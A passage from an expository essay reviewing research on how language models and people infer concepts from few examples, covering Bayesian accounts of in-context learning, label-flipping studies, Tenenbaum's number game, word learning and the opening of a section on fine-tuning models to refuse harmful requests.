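They also prove that the predictions become as good as possible as the number of examples grows, provided the right task is distinguishable from its rivals. For each rival, they divide the probability it gives to the whole prompt by the probability the right task gives. This ratio is exp(n·r), where n is the number of examples and r is the average log ratio per example. If r settles at a negative number, the rival's weight shrinks towards zero. If the rival explains every example as well as the right task does, r is zero and the examples never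 eliminate it. The right task's advantage must also be large enough to offset the oddness of a prompt that strings unrelated examples together.

The proof covers text generated by a hidden Markov model, a statistical process far simpler than English. Small networks that the researchers trained on such text improved with more examples and with longer ones. Longer examples help because the inputs are also evidence of what the task is. A prompt full of film reviews suggests a task about film reviews, whatever the labels are.

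### Two features that predict the label equally well

Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, tested which rule a model adopts when two fit the examples in its prompt. In one of their prompts, every text with the label 1 was a positive film review and every text with the label 0 was a negative restaurant review, so the label could depend on sentiment or on subject. A positive restaurant review distinguishes the two rules, because it gets a 1 under the sentiment rule and a 0 under the subject rule.

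Each prompt had sixteen examples, eight for each label, in random order. The labels were bare digits, which gave no hint of what they stood for. The researchers repeated each test with three sets of examples and scored the model on 1,200 disambiguating cases. In every case the two features pointed to different labels, so a model that followed one feature 70% of the time followed the other 30%, and a score of 50% meant no overall preference. The researchers tested two versions of GPT-3: the base model, davinci, and text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions.

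With reviews, both models followed sentiment far more often than features such as length, capital letters and final punctuation. Averaged over all the competing features, text-davinci-002 followed sentiment in 97% of cases and davinci, the base model, in 89%. When sentiment competed with subject, however, davinci's split was only 56 to 44. The two models also differed on harder tasks. When judging whether one sentence follows from another, davinci used the intended feature in only 32% of cases, against 66% for text-davinci-002. Davinci often relied on shallow features instead, such as whether the two sentences shared words. Further training may therefore have changed which rule the model took from the same examples.

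Neither model clearly favoured one feature when the examples came from a collection of online comments that people had labelled as toxic or not. Both models' answers matched toxicity in 46% of the disambiguating cases. When toxicity and the religion a comment mentioned implied different labels, text-davinci-002's answers matched religion in 58% of cases. A developer who gave it those sixteen examples so that it would identify toxic comments would have got answers that matched religion more often than toxicity.

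The researchers then tried to steer the models towards a chosen feature by adding an instruction, replacing the labels 0 and 1 with meaningful words, or swapping half of the examples for disambiguating ones. They also tried attaching a reason to each example. The table shows how often text-davinci-002 still followed the first feature when the researchers wanted it to follow the second.

| First feature / wanted feature | No steering | Instruction | Label words | Eight disambiguating examples |
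|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment / film or restaurant | 92% | 1% | under 1% | under 1% |
| Sentiment / final punctuation | 99% | 85% | 97% | 98% |
| Toxicity / religion mentioned | 42% | 9% | 8% | 22% |
| Answer to a question / question word | 80% | 84% | under 1% | 69% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another / shared words | 61% | 65% | 64% | 48% |

Any of the three methods was enough to make the model sort reviews by subject. Almost nothing made it sort them by punctuation, even when half of the examples contradicted the sentiment rule. This is hard to reconcile with the simplest form of the Bayesian account, because with the probabilities in the rifle case, eight disambiguating labels would favour the punctuation rule by a factor of 19⁸, or about 17 billion. Perhaps the model had an extremely low prior for that rule, did not detect the punctuation, or was not using the evidence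 in a Bayesian way. Si and colleagues suspect that some features, such as shared words, are hard for models to recognise.

The fourth row shows that the names of labels can affect a model's behaviour more than examples do. The labels "be" and "do" made the model sort questions by their question word almost every time, while eight examples of the same rule mostly failed to do so.

Steering towards toxicity was harder than steering away from it. When the label words answered the question "Toxic?", text-davinci-002 followed toxicity in 53% of cases. An instruction that explained "toxic" as harmful, malicious, derogatory and so on raised this to 60%. The test may explain part of the shortfall, because it counts every disagreement with the human labellers as a failure. The model may have sorted by a different concept of toxicity from theirs, whereas people rarely disagree about which religion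 a comment mentions.

### Do the labels matter?

If examples mainly help a model recognise a familiar task, wrong labels might do little harm. Min, Lyu and colleagues tested this in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022), using six models, including GPT-3, and 26 datasets ranging from hate speech to science questions. They gave each model sixteen examples and replaced the correct labels with labels drawn at random from the same set. For nearly all the models, performance fell by at most about five percentage points, and the average drop on classification tasks was 2.6 points. In some tests, examples with only wrong labels kept more than 90% of the benefit of correct ones, although one model, GPT-J, lost nearly ten points on classification.

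Other parts of the examples mattered more. Several models lost between 3 and 16 points when unrelated sentences replaced the inputs. Models that predicted labels in the ordinary way lost between 5 and 16 points when random English words replaced the usual labels. When the examples no longer paired texts with labels, models did about as badly as with no examples, or worse. These results fit the Bayesian account, since film reviews next to the words "positive" and "negative" suggest sentiment analysis, regardless of which word goes with which review. Min and colleagues concluded that a model "may ignore the task defined by the demonstrations" and rely instead on what it learned in pretraining.

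Random labels are a weak test, however. When there are two possible labels, about half of the random ones are right by chance, so the set doesn't point to any rival rule. There are also exceptions to the averages, such as GPT-J's loss of nearly 14 points on financial news. Flipping every label does define a clear rule, and a model that follows it should get nearly every answer wrong by the original labels.

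Wei, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, flipped the labels in this way, with sixteen examples for each label. Small models hardly changed their answers. The accuracy of text-davinci-002, measured against the original labels, fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, so it mostly followed the flipped rule. Even the largest plain GPT-3 model's accuracy fell only to chance. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) also found that flipped labels usually made the Llama and Falcon models significantly worse. Labels can therefore change a model's answers, although Min and colleagues were right that a model may do well without correct ones.

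Wei and colleagues also replaced the labels with "foo" and "bar", so the words gave no clue to what the labels meant. Large models lost little accuracy. On hate speech, two of OpenAI's smaller Codex models did no better than guessing, while a larger one scored above 80%.

Neither result requires the model to learn a new concept. A model that calls good reviews "negative" still separates good reviews from bad ones and has only swapped the names. A model that learns to write "foo" beside hate speech has attached a new word to a distinction it could already draw. Wei and colleagues came closer to creating a concept when they had models sort data by an arbitrary linear boundary that no ordinary word describes, using meaningless labels. Large enough models could do this. But a defender of the Bayesian account could reply that the models had already learned in training how to fit a boundary to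 data.

Training Google's PaLM models to follow instructions made them better at learning made-up labels like "foo" and "bar", but worse at following flipped labels. With every label flipped, plain PaLM's accuracy against the original labels fell as low as 31%, while the instruction-trained versions never fell clearly below guessing. So a company that wants "harmful" to cover questions about its unreleased products might do better with a made-up label than with a familiar word that already has a strong meaning for the model. However, the text-davinci-002 result shows that instruction training does not always prevent a model from following flipped labels.

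The effect of size is less clear than these results suggest. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) reported that small models never learn flipped sentiment labels. It partly relies on a score of zero for answers that matched both the true label and the flipped one, but no answer could match both. Its better evidence is that the models followed the flipped labels 51.6% and 52.6% of the time on two sets of reviews, close to chance. But *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) found that models with just over a billion weights could learn flipped labels, including "hate" swapped with "non-hate". That result came partly from networks with a different design, so size alone does not determine whether a model can learn flipped labels.

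### Labels on which people disagree

Flipping the labels is a simple change because the old and new rules divide the cases in the same place. People teaching a model a word like "harmful" usually want to move the dividing line, and research on emotion labels suggests that this is harder. *The Strong Pull of Prior Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2024) tested models on texts that could express several emotions at once. It compared their answers with the human labels and with an estimate of what each model would have answered from prior knowledge alone. The answers were closer to the estimate than to the human labels, and this difference was greater in larger models.

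This seems to contradict the finding that larger models follow flipped labels more readily. The emotion study suggests this may be because different datasets can map the same texts to emotions in very different ways. A model given a new dataset then has to adjust many overlapping boundaries between emotions at once, using only a few examples. *Larger Language Models Don't Care How You Think* (2024) extended the tests to moral labels. Asking models to reason step by step did not help, even though their reasoning was sensible and coherent.

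*Humans Hallucinate Too* (Chochlakis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) included the test text and its label among the examples, so models only had to copy the label. They sometimes gave a different one anyway. The researchers treat such a failure as a sign that the human label may be a mistake, and propose replacing it with the model's label. This could correct real mistakes. But if the human label recorded a reasonable minority view, replacing it would bring the data closer to the model's existing concept, which the examples were meant to change.

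### Using a rule and stating it

We could try to find out which rule a model has taken from the examples by asking it. *An Incomplete Loop* (Liu, Neubig and Andreas, 2024) compared a model's ability to use examples with its ability to state the rule behind them. The study used forty functions of the form ax + b and gave the model five input-output pairs for each problem. For the function 20x − 13, the pairs could include (4, 67) and (9, 167), and the right answer for 15 is 287. Two different points determine a straight line, so once the model knew the form of the function, only one function fit the pairs.

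GPT-4-turbo could usually state the function: its values for a and b correlated with the true ones at 0.91 and 0.85. Yet it gave the right answer only about 30% of the time when it answered directly from the examples, compared with 96% when the researchers told it the function. For GPT-3.5-turbo, stating the right function and giving the right answer were almost uncorrelated (0.0013), and it could do either without the other.

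The pattern was similar in an artificial language, where "lug" meant blue and "bluf" meant that the previous colour should appear twice. Explaining a word's meaning correctly generally had little connection with translating correctly. Two models translated better with their own guesses at the rules, some of them wrong, than with the true rules. In Kalamang, a real language with fewer than 200 speakers, the two tasks had a small positive connection, but the models were poor at both.

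A model might therefore define "harmful" well but sort requests by something else, or sort them well but define the word badly. However, the 30% figure for GPT-4-turbo is for immediate answers. When the researchers had models propose a function first and then apply it, the models were much more accurate on the number problems. Reasoning models work in roughly this way, writing out intermediate steps before they answer, so the gap may be smaller for them.

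### Do reasoning models still need examples?

Results from 2025 and 2026 suggest that examples still help with subjective labels, though they help stronger models less. *TextReasoningBench* (Guo, Zhang and Qin, 2026) compared prompts containing four examples with prompts containing none. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-5's accuracy rose from 85.5% to 89.0% on irony and from 82.9% to 86.0% on sarcasm, but by only 1.7 points on sorting news stories by topic. Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, gained 11.7 points on irony and 13.6 on sarcasm. But examples lowered its accuracy by three points on sorting questions by type when it answered without reasoning.

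On reasoning problems, *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) found that strong models usually did as well or better with no worked examples. The examples mainly showed them how to format an answer. The two findings are compatible because the right answer to a reasoning problem doesn't usually depend on how the teacher uses a word, whereas examples of irony can show a model what a particular group of labellers counts as ironic. GPT-5 has since had several successors, which may need examples even less.

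The choice of examples also continues to matter. *Demonstrations, CoT, and Prompting* (2026) gave models with 30 billion and 235 billion weights two, four or eight examples per prompt, which were either ambiguous or identified the task. Accuracy was higher with the identifying examples, and the gap generally widened as the number of examples grew. This is roughly what we would expect from the rifle case, because more ambiguous examples add little evidence about which rule is right.

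Longer reasoning also cannot make up for evidence missing from the examples. *An Asymptotic Theory of Chain-of-Thought in In-Context Learning* (2026) analyses a mathematical model of reasoning in which too few examples in the prompt leave some error, however long the reasoning continues. The theory is about a simplified learner, though, and a real model could also use its background knowledge to work out what the teacher probably wants.

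The instruction above the examples may also work against them. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) considers instructions that the model did not see paired with the intended task in pretraining. Such an instruction can lead the model away from the task that the examples show. When the instructions vary within a prompt, the model settles on the right task only if the evidence from the examples grows faster than the confusion from the instructions.

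### Hundreds of examples

Some models can now take in several million tokens (words or word fragments), so a developer can put hundreds or thousands of examples in a prompt, which researchers call many-shot prompting. Real models often do worse when given more examples, although an ideal Bayesian learner should not, on average, do worse with more relevant evidence. *Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models* (2025) found that performance rose with the first examples and then declined, dropping sharply beyond 900 examples even in larger models. In *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers* (2026), accuracy eventually fell below the level the model reached with no examples.

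The latter study gives two reasons: long prompts impair reasoning, and examples can distract a model from the problem in front of it. In settings where examples already hurt performance overall, accuracy was 68.1% with random examples but only 26.5% with solved problems retrieved from the training data. Models also did worse with longer inputs on *CL-bench* (2026), which tests whether they can learn from new material in their input and apply it. Most solved 25–35% of tasks with short inputs, but only 5–10% when the input exceeded 32,000 tokens. More reasoning effort helped many of them with the longer inputs.

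Choosing examples carefully can also help. Golchin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Compute-Optimal Many-Shot In-Context Learning*, improved results by combining a large fixed set of random examples with a few that resembled the case at hand. For a request about a rifle, those few might be labelled questions about weapons.

### The same examples in a prompt and in fine-tuning

A model may generalise differently from examples when it is fine-tuned on them than when they are in its prompt. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash the same invented facts both ways. One set described fictional celebrities, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time". After fine-tuning on sentences that put the name first, the model almost never picked the right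 name when given only the description. With all the sentences in its prompt instead, it was nearly always right.

Putting the information in the prompt also worked better than fine-tuning with nonsense statements. For example, the model had to infer from "femp are more dangerous than glon" that glon are less dangerous than femp. The advantage almost disappeared when the model was given only the larger category that a made-up category belonged to. The researchers also had a model draw inferences from the sentences in a prompt, then added those inferences to the training data. With this addition, fine-tuning often worked as well as the prompt or better.

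These experiments taught facts, and their results may not apply to learning what a word covers. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) is closer to concept learning because its models had to learn formal languages, which are sets of strings that obey an artificial grammar. Fine-tuning worked better than learning from a prompt on new strings from the same distribution as the examples, but the two methods did equally well on strings from outside it. The methods' inductive biases were similar at first but diverged as the models learned the language better. Learning from a prompt also depended more on which symbols the language used, even when the grammar was the same.

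The number of examples also affects the comparison. In *Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models*, three examples in a prompt worked as well as fine-tuning on 5,000, but with more examples, results from fine-tuning kept improving while results from prompting got worse. None of these three comparisons used a contested word such as "harmful".

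## How do people learn a concept from a few examples, and do models do the same?

Children learn what "dog" covers after hearing people call a few animals dogs, usually without anyone listing all the animals that aren't dogs. A few dogs fit many concepts, just as six labelled requests fit many rules, so children need some way to choose among the concepts. One proposal is that people treat examples as a sample of what the word covers. If the first three examples of a word are all Dalmatians, the word probably applies only to Dalmatians, because three examples drawn from all dogs would be unlikely to all be Dalmatians. On this account, examples can count against a concept even when they fit it. That was impossible in the rifle case, where sixty more bomb requests did not help separate the injury rule from the weapon rule.

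### The number game

In *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning* (1999), Tenenbaum tested this idea with a game. A computer program accepts some of the numbers from 1 to 100. The player sees one or more numbers chosen at random from those the program accepts, and judges which others it would accept. A concept h is a set of numbers, such as the even numbers or the numbers from 30 to 45.

Tenenbaum's model of the player is Bayesian, like the account of few-shot prompting by Xie and colleagues. Its prior, p(h), gives a starting probability to 33 mathematical concepts, such as squares and multiples of ten, and to all 5,050 unbroken ranges of numbers. The likelihood is the probability of drawing the examples X if h is the right concept. If h contains |h| numbers and there are n examples, then

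p(X | h) = 1/|h|ⁿ, if every example belongs to h

p(X | h) = 0, otherwise

Each member of a smaller concept is more likely to be drawn as an example than each member of a larger one, so every further example that fits both multiplies the smaller concept's advantage. Tenenbaum calls this the size principle.

Suppose the player sees 16. There are fifty even numbers up to 100 and six powers of two from 2 to 64, so the probability of drawing 16 is 1/50 under "even" and 1/6 under "powers of two". The example favours "powers of two" by 50/6, or about 8 to 1, before accounting for the priors. After 16, 8, 2 and 64, the ratio is (50/6)⁴, or about 4,800 to 1. (Counting 1 as a power of two lowers it to about 2,600 to 1.) The evidence against "even" is that numbers like 10 and 38 haven't come up, not that the program has rejected any even numbers.

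To judge a new number, the player adds up the probabilities of all the concepts that contain it. Suppose "even" and "powers of two" are the only candidates, with priors of 0.9 and 0.1. The probability that the program accepts 10 is 0.52 after 16 alone and 0.002 after all four examples.

Eight people played the game, and their ratings followed this pattern. When shown only 16, they rated most numbers about equally, with 8 a little higher than 9, and 17 a little higher than 87. After 16, 8, 2 and 64, they rated nearly all numbers close to 1 if they were powers of two and close to 0 if they were not. When the examples were 16, 23, 19 and 20, which share no simple property, ratings fell with distance from the examples and dropped below 0.5 after two or three places. The model accounted for 91% of the variation in people's ratings. A version without the size principle accounted for 74%, and a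 version that always used the smallest concept that fit the examples accounted for 47%.

The last version worked well for 16, 8, 2 and 64, where "powers of two" covers far fewer numbers than "even". It did badly with 16 alone, and with 16, 23, 19 and 20, because it relied on a single narrow concept when many others were still plausible, and so accepted too few numbers. The model matched people's ratings better when it averaged over all the concepts that fit the examples.

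The size principle also depends on the prior. "Powers of two except 4 and 32" fits 16, 8, 2 and 64 too, and because it has four members rather than six, the size principle favours it over "powers of two" by (6/4)⁴, or about 5 to 1. People still favour "powers of two" only because they give the alternative a very low prior, as they do with quus. Xu and Tenenbaum (2007) point out in *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference* that a learner who gave every possible set of objects the same prior would always prefer the set that contains just the examples, and would never extend a word to anything new. So people still need an inductive bias, but once they have one, the size principle lets them learn much more from a few examples.

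### Dogs and Dalmatians

Xu and Tenenbaum applied the model to learning words. They showed 22 students photographs of objects with a made-up name, such as "fep", and asked them to pick out the other feps from 24 more photographs. After seeing one Dalmatian, the students extended the word to other dogs 76% of the time and to other animals 9% of the time. After three Dalmatians, these figures fell to 16% and 1%. After three different kinds of dog, the students extended the word to other dogs 91% of the time, and after three different animals, they extended it to other animals 87% of the time. All these percentages are averages that include results from similar sets of vegetables and vehicles.

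Three- and four-year-olds did something similar with toys. They chose toys from the middle category, such as other dogs, 31% of the time after one example and 13% after three narrow ones. Their choices were much less consistent than the adults', perhaps because choosing freely among 24 toys was too hard for them.

Later work showed that the effect depends on the order of the questions. *Visual Similarity in Adult Word Extension and Artificial Word Learning* (Vera, 2026) reanalysed twelve online experiments with 520 people, which Molly Lewis and Michael Frank had run to replicate the original result. Lewis and Frank found a large effect when people saw the single example first, but it disappeared, and in some versions reversed, when people saw the sets of three first. The size principle doesn't predict this. Perhaps people who have just learned several words carry over expectations about how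 broad the next one will be, which would change their priors.

Vera also tested a simpler explanation, that people extend a word to whatever looks like the examples. Image-recognition networks measured how different each test photograph looked from the examples, and people were less likely to choose photographs that differed more. But photographs of other animals looked about as different from three Dalmatians as from three assorted animals, and people extended the word to other animals 1.1% of the time for sets like the first and 77.5% of the time for sets like the second. Similarity, at least as these networks measure it, therefore doesn't capture what people infer from the range of the examples.

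### Who chose the examples?

The size principle assumes that the examples are drawn from the concept itself. But to get training data for a word like "harmful", developers often collect requests from a general source and then have people label them. A bomb request is then equally likely to appear whichever rule is right, so every rule that fits the labels has the same likelihood, however narrow it is. The earlier calculation for the rifle question assumed that requests were collected this way.

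The result would be different if the teacher chose harmful requests to illustrate the word. Suppose one harmful request in ten mentions a weapon, and the teacher draws three at random from all the harmful ones. The chance that all three mention a weapon is one in a thousand. Three such examples favour "harmful and mentions a weapon" over plain "harmful" by 1,000 to 1, before taking priors into account. Someone learning a made-up word this way could reasonably conclude that it meant armed violence and didn't apply to persuading a diabetic to stop taking insulin. With a familiar word like "harmful", the learner's prior would probably prevent this.

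People take account of who chose the examples. In *Sensitivity to Sampling in Bayesian Word Learning* (2007), Xu and Tenenbaum taught adults and children names for unfamiliar objects. Either a teacher who knew the word chose which objects to name, or the learners did. When the teacher chose, both age groups applied the word only to the objects most similar to the examples. They extended it further when they had chosen the examples themselves. This makes sense, because learners who don't know what a word covers can't choose examples from only those things.

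A good teacher chooses examples deliberately rather than at random. *A Rational Account of Pedagogical Reasoning* (Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths, 2014) describes a teacher who favours examples that will lead the learner to the right concept, and a learner who expects this. In the number game, suppose "even" and "powers of two" are the only candidates and start out equally probable. A learner who assumes random sampling gives "even" a probability of 0.11 after seeing 16, but is certain of "even" after seeing 10. So a helpful teacher of "even" will tend to avoid 16. If the teacher chooses each number in proportion to how strongly it would make this learner believe in "even", the probability of choosing 16 is 0.0024, compared with 0.02 for a random draw. A teacher of "powers of two" still chooses 16 one time in six. A learner who expects such a teacher and sees 16 therefore favours "powers of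 two" by about 69 to 1, instead of 8 to 1.

This only works if the teacher can anticipate the learner's mistakes. The teacher who labelled the six requests left out the rifle question, presumably because it wouldn't occur to a person that "harmful" might mean "mentions a weapon". Those examples may help a person but still mislead a program that counts words. Developers can add near misses to their data to rule out such mistakes, but they must first know which mistakes a model is likely to make.

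### Learning a moral rule from its violations

The size principle may also explain why people tend to read moral rules narrowly. A rule against an act, such as "don't leave toys on the stairs", forbids less than a rule about the outcome, such as "don't let there be toys on the stairs". A child who walks past another child's toys breaks only the second rule. Everything that breaks the first rule also breaks the second, so the two are related like "powers of two" and "even".

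Shaun Nichols and colleagues (2016), in *Rational Learners and Moral Rules*, argue that children could learn the difference from a few violations, even though nobody explains it to them. Suppose half of all violations of the outcome rule are cases of leaving somebody else's toys on the stairs. If a child hears five scoldings and all are for putting toys there, the evidence favours the act rule by 2⁵, or 32 to 1. Nichols and colleagues also gave adults sample violations of unfamiliar rules. The adults tended to infer an act rule when every sample showed someone causing the forbidden result, but inferred the broader outcome rule when some samples showed people merely allowing it.

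These results challenge the view that people need an innate moral grammar, or a special emotional reaction, to distinguish doing harm from allowing it. But the argument assumes that the learner is already considering both rules, and that the scoldings are a fair sample of violations. Parents might object to both doing and allowing harm but notice only the first. The lack of scoldings for allowing harm would then be weak evidence that the rule permits it. The same doubt applies to a safety dataset. If its harmful examples are all requests for help in hurting someone, the labels don't show whether the developer also wants the model to speak up when a user is about to get hurt by accident.

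### Language models in the number game

*Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models* (Bazigaran and Sohn, 2025) compared people with o1-mini, a small reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2024. The human answers came from a public collection covering 255 sets of one to four numbers. For each set, the researchers asked o1-mini about every number from 1 to 100 and repeated this ten times. They then measured how far the answers from people and from o1-mini diverged from Tenenbaum's model, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1. The average divergence was 0.36 for people and 0.56 for o1-mini.

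Most of the difference came from sets with a single number. When shown only the number 15 or only the number 10, people accepted some nearby numbers and some multiples of five, whereas o1-mini accepted few numbers besides the example. With four examples, o1-mini matched the Bayesian model about as closely as people did.

The researchers then changed parts of the Bayesian model to see which version best matched each set of answers. Lower figures mean a closer match.

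| Version of the Bayesian model | Divergence from people | Divergence from o1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| Standard, with its settings fitted to the answers | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| Without the size principle | 0.33 | 0.65 |
| Uses only the single most probable concept | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Uses only the concept with the highest likelihood, ignoring priors | 0.66 | 0.42 |

The last row helps explain why o1-mini hardly generalised from one number. The range that contains only 15 gives 15 the highest likelihood, so a learner that ignored priors would pick that range and accept no other number. This is the problem Xu and Tenenbaum described. The match with o1-mini is far from exact, though, and other processes could produce the same answers. The model fit people's answers best when it averaged over many concepts.

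The table supports the size principle less than Tenenbaum's own experiment did. With the settings fixed, removing the principle slightly improved the match to people, from 0.36 to 0.33. Lake, Jagadish and Jiang (2026), in *More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models*, found specific cases where people depart from the principle. For the examples 66 and 78, Tenenbaum's model gives "multiples of six" a probability of 0.53 and "even" only 0.05, but people's answers mostly suggest "even". Perhaps they don't notice that both numbers are multiples of six, or don't find it interesting. After seeing 8, 80 and 48, people also accepted numbers in the eighties, most of which aren't multiples of eight.

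Other language models made the opposite mistake from o1-mini. *On Language Models' Sensitivity to Suspicious Coincidences* (Padmanabhan, Misra and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on sets of numbers that fit at least two concepts. When asked directly, the models accepted far too many numbers. Llama-3-8B accepted 85%, while people accepted 24%. None of the models shifted much towards the smallest fitting concept as the number of examples increased, although GPT-4o shifted slightly.

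GPT-4o could nearly always identify whether a number was prime or a multiple of six, so its problem was not a lack of knowledge. When the researchers listed the properties of every number in the prompt, its preference for the smallest fitting concept became about as strong as people's. Two worked examples with the reasoning written out had a similar effect. GPT-4o could therefore show this preference when the prompt drew on the relevant concepts, but it didn't reliably use them without that help. The other models benefited less consistently.

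### Newer models

All these models are now old. *CogGym* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ran 258 psychology experiments on 50 models released between April 2024 and April 2026, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2. One experiment was the number game, with the same human data that Bazigaran and Sohn used. After seeing 15, 39 and 35, only 18% of people thought the program would produce 41. The three models named above each answered yes in all ten runs, giving the reason that 41 is odd, like the earlier numbers.

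This case is a poor measure of the typical gap, because the researchers chose it as an example of severe disagreement and only eleven people had answered the question. But it shows a different tendency from o1-mini's failure to generalise. Wu and colleagues think people hedged between "odd numbers" and "numbers in the teens and thirties", while the models committed to the first simple rule that fit. Nothing in the examples rules out 41, so the models' answer is a mistake only if the aim is to extend the examples as people do, which is usually a developer's aim in teaching "harmful".

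Across the text experiments, the best model's average answers accounted for 59% of the variation in people's average answers, compared with 93% when one group of people was used to predict another. Larger models came closer to people, but models improved much more slowly on these experiments than on mathematics and programming. Some models could identify the published study behind an experiment, so they may have seen it in training, but identifying the study had no clear relation to how well they matched people.

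The models' answers also varied less than people's. When asked the same question repeatedly, GPT-5.2 showed 72% of the variability found among people, compared with 38% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 10% for Claude Opus 4.7. Repeated answers from one model aren't really comparable to answers from different people, since one person asked ten times might be just as consistent. The models matched people more closely when asked to estimate how people's answers would be distributed. On the text experiments, Gemini's typical divergence from people fell from 0.29 to 0.11. It could often predict that people would disagree about a case, even though its own answers to that case hardly varied.

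Developers can also train a model to generalise more like people. Lake and colleagues first trained a small network to imitate Tenenbaum's model, using artificial examples, and then fine-tuned it on people's answers. For sets of numbers it had not seen, the correlation between its answers and people's was 0.81, compared with 0.66 for Tenenbaum's model and 0.54 for a network trained only on people's answers. The human data helped much more when the network already had a suitable bias. But this network was built for one game, and nobody has a Bayesian model of "harmful" for a network to imitate.

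### People don't fully agree either

People do not always find the intended concept, so models should not be compared with an ideal human learner who does. Lake and colleagues reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people learned 108 artificial concepts, such as "the largest blue object in the set". Participants sorted 25 sets of objects, received the right answers after each set, and could look back at all the earlier ones. They averaged 78% correct, compared with the 56% they would have scored by answering "no" every time. Many seemed to use a simpler rule, such as "blue".

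The order of the examples also affects what people learn, although it makes no difference in Tenenbaum's model. *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code* (Piriyakulkij, Acquaviva and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with the numbers 30, 31, 33, 24, 21, 36 and 39, all multiples of three except 31. People who saw 31 second tended to settle on numbers around 30, and stuck with that as the evidence for multiples of three built up. People who saw 31 near the end settled on multiples of three and ignored the exception. Two people could therefore learn different concepts from the same examples in different orders, even if neither was careless.

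Such differences persist in everyday words. Louis Marti, Celeste Kidd and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, asked people how similar various animals were and what features they had, and asked similar questions about politicians. From the answers, they estimated that people hold at least ten to thirty different versions of even a common noun's meaning. Participants greatly overestimated how many others shared their answers.

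This doesn't mean that people use "penguin" in thirty different ways. Two people can disagree about whether penguins are heavy and still apply the word to exactly the same birds. Such differences are more likely to affect which requests people call "harmful", because there is no agreed set of harmful requests. If people overestimate agreement about that word too, a teacher may think a few examples are enough because the rest seems obvious. The teacher would then be surprised when annotators disagreed, even if each of them had applied the word sensibly.

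Whether a model generalises as people do therefore depends on whether it is compared with people's average answers or with one person's. The average answers are stable, as the 93% figure shows, so a model can be compared with them. But an individual person may also differ from the average, so a model that disagrees with one teacher about a borderline request has not necessarily generalised in an inhuman way.

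### What people have besides labels

Children also get a lot of information that isn't in a list of labelled examples, and can often tell what a speaker is trying to do. Frank, Goodman and Tenenbaum (2009) note that people often talk about things that are out of sight, so theories of word learning tend to appeal to social cues such as the direction of the speaker's gaze. An adult labelling requests for a company also has some idea what the company wants the labels for.

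Models can infer purposes from text to some extent, but not always as people do. In another case, which Wu and colleagues chose because model and human answers disagreed severely, a man is asked whether his new laptop was expensive and replies, "It cost $51." People gave only about 19% of their probability to a price of exactly $51 and spread the rest over prices such as $50, $500 and $1,000. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 100% to $51 every time. The same model matched people almost perfectly on other experiments, so this case doesn't show that models can't take a speaker's purposes into account.

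People can choose which cases to be corrected on, whereas models are corrected often during fine-tuning but only on cases that someone else selected. Piriyakulkij and colleagues studied a game in which players try to find a hidden rule by building arrangements of coloured shapes and asking whether each one follows it. A player who suspects that the rule is "contains a red block" can test this by building something without one. In the rifle case, a learner would do the same by asking the teacher about the rifle.

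GPT-4 alone didn't reproduce people's pattern of successes and errors in this game. The match was much closer when the researchers used GPT-4 to suggest rules and a separate program to track how probable each one was. In an online shopping task, a similar system asked customers more informative questions than ordinary prompting did. So a system built on a language model can look for cases that help distinguish between interpretations. A model can't do this during ordinary fine-tuning on a fixed dataset, though a deployed assistant can ask its user.

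People can also learn from explanations. A parent can tell a child that the rifle is safe to clean once it is unloaded, which gives the child much more information than the label "harmless". Models can use explanations too. In the number game, a prompt that spelled out what each number had in common with others improved GPT-4o's performance. Developers can therefore add the explanation that a bare label lacks.

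Consequences are harder to supply to a model. A person who wrongly thinks something is harmless may get hurt, or see someone else get hurt, and revise the concept without anyone providing a label. A model learns about consequences mainly through descriptions and scores. Wu and colleagues suggest this may be part of why models have improved faster at mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers and training can reward the correct ones. Computers cannot check most moral judgements this way.

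It is unclear how much this matters, because people also learn about many harms from others. For example, almost everyone learns that bombs are dangerous without being near one. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* that text can teach a model a good deal about how people organise the world. They gave a Llama model descriptions of things and recorded its internal states as it worked out the matching words. The similarities between these states correlated at 0.78 with people's ratings of how similar pairs of words were. The same method predicted people's choice of the odd one out from three pictures of objects with 52% accuracy, compared with 33% for guessing.

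A model can therefore start with many of the same candidate concepts as a person without having handled any of the objects. That should help it learn from a few labels, but it doesn't ensure that the model will give those concepts the same priors as a person would. The three models that accepted 41 surely had the concept of a range of numbers, and people surely had the concept of an odd number, but the models and the people gave these concepts different weights.

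## What does fine-tuning on labelled examples teach a model?

Developers who want an assistant to refuse harmful requests in every conversation usually fine-tune it on harmful requests paired with refusals and harmless requests paired with helpful answers. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, write the quantity that this training reduces as

α × (loss on harmful requests) + (1 − α) × (loss on harmless requests)

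The loss rises as the model gives the training response a lower probability. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the harmful requests count, and at α = 1 the harmless ones don't count. Any feature of a request that predicts a refusal can help reduce the total loss, even if it has nothing to do with harm.

### How refusal becomes tied to wording

A program could score requests on three features from the earlier table: likely injury, a mention of a weapon, and a request for instructions. It takes a starting score, adds a weight for each feature the request has, and refuses with probability 1/(1 + e^(−score)). All three weights start at zero. Every harmful request in the table has all three features and every harmless one has none, so each training step changes the three weights by the same amount.

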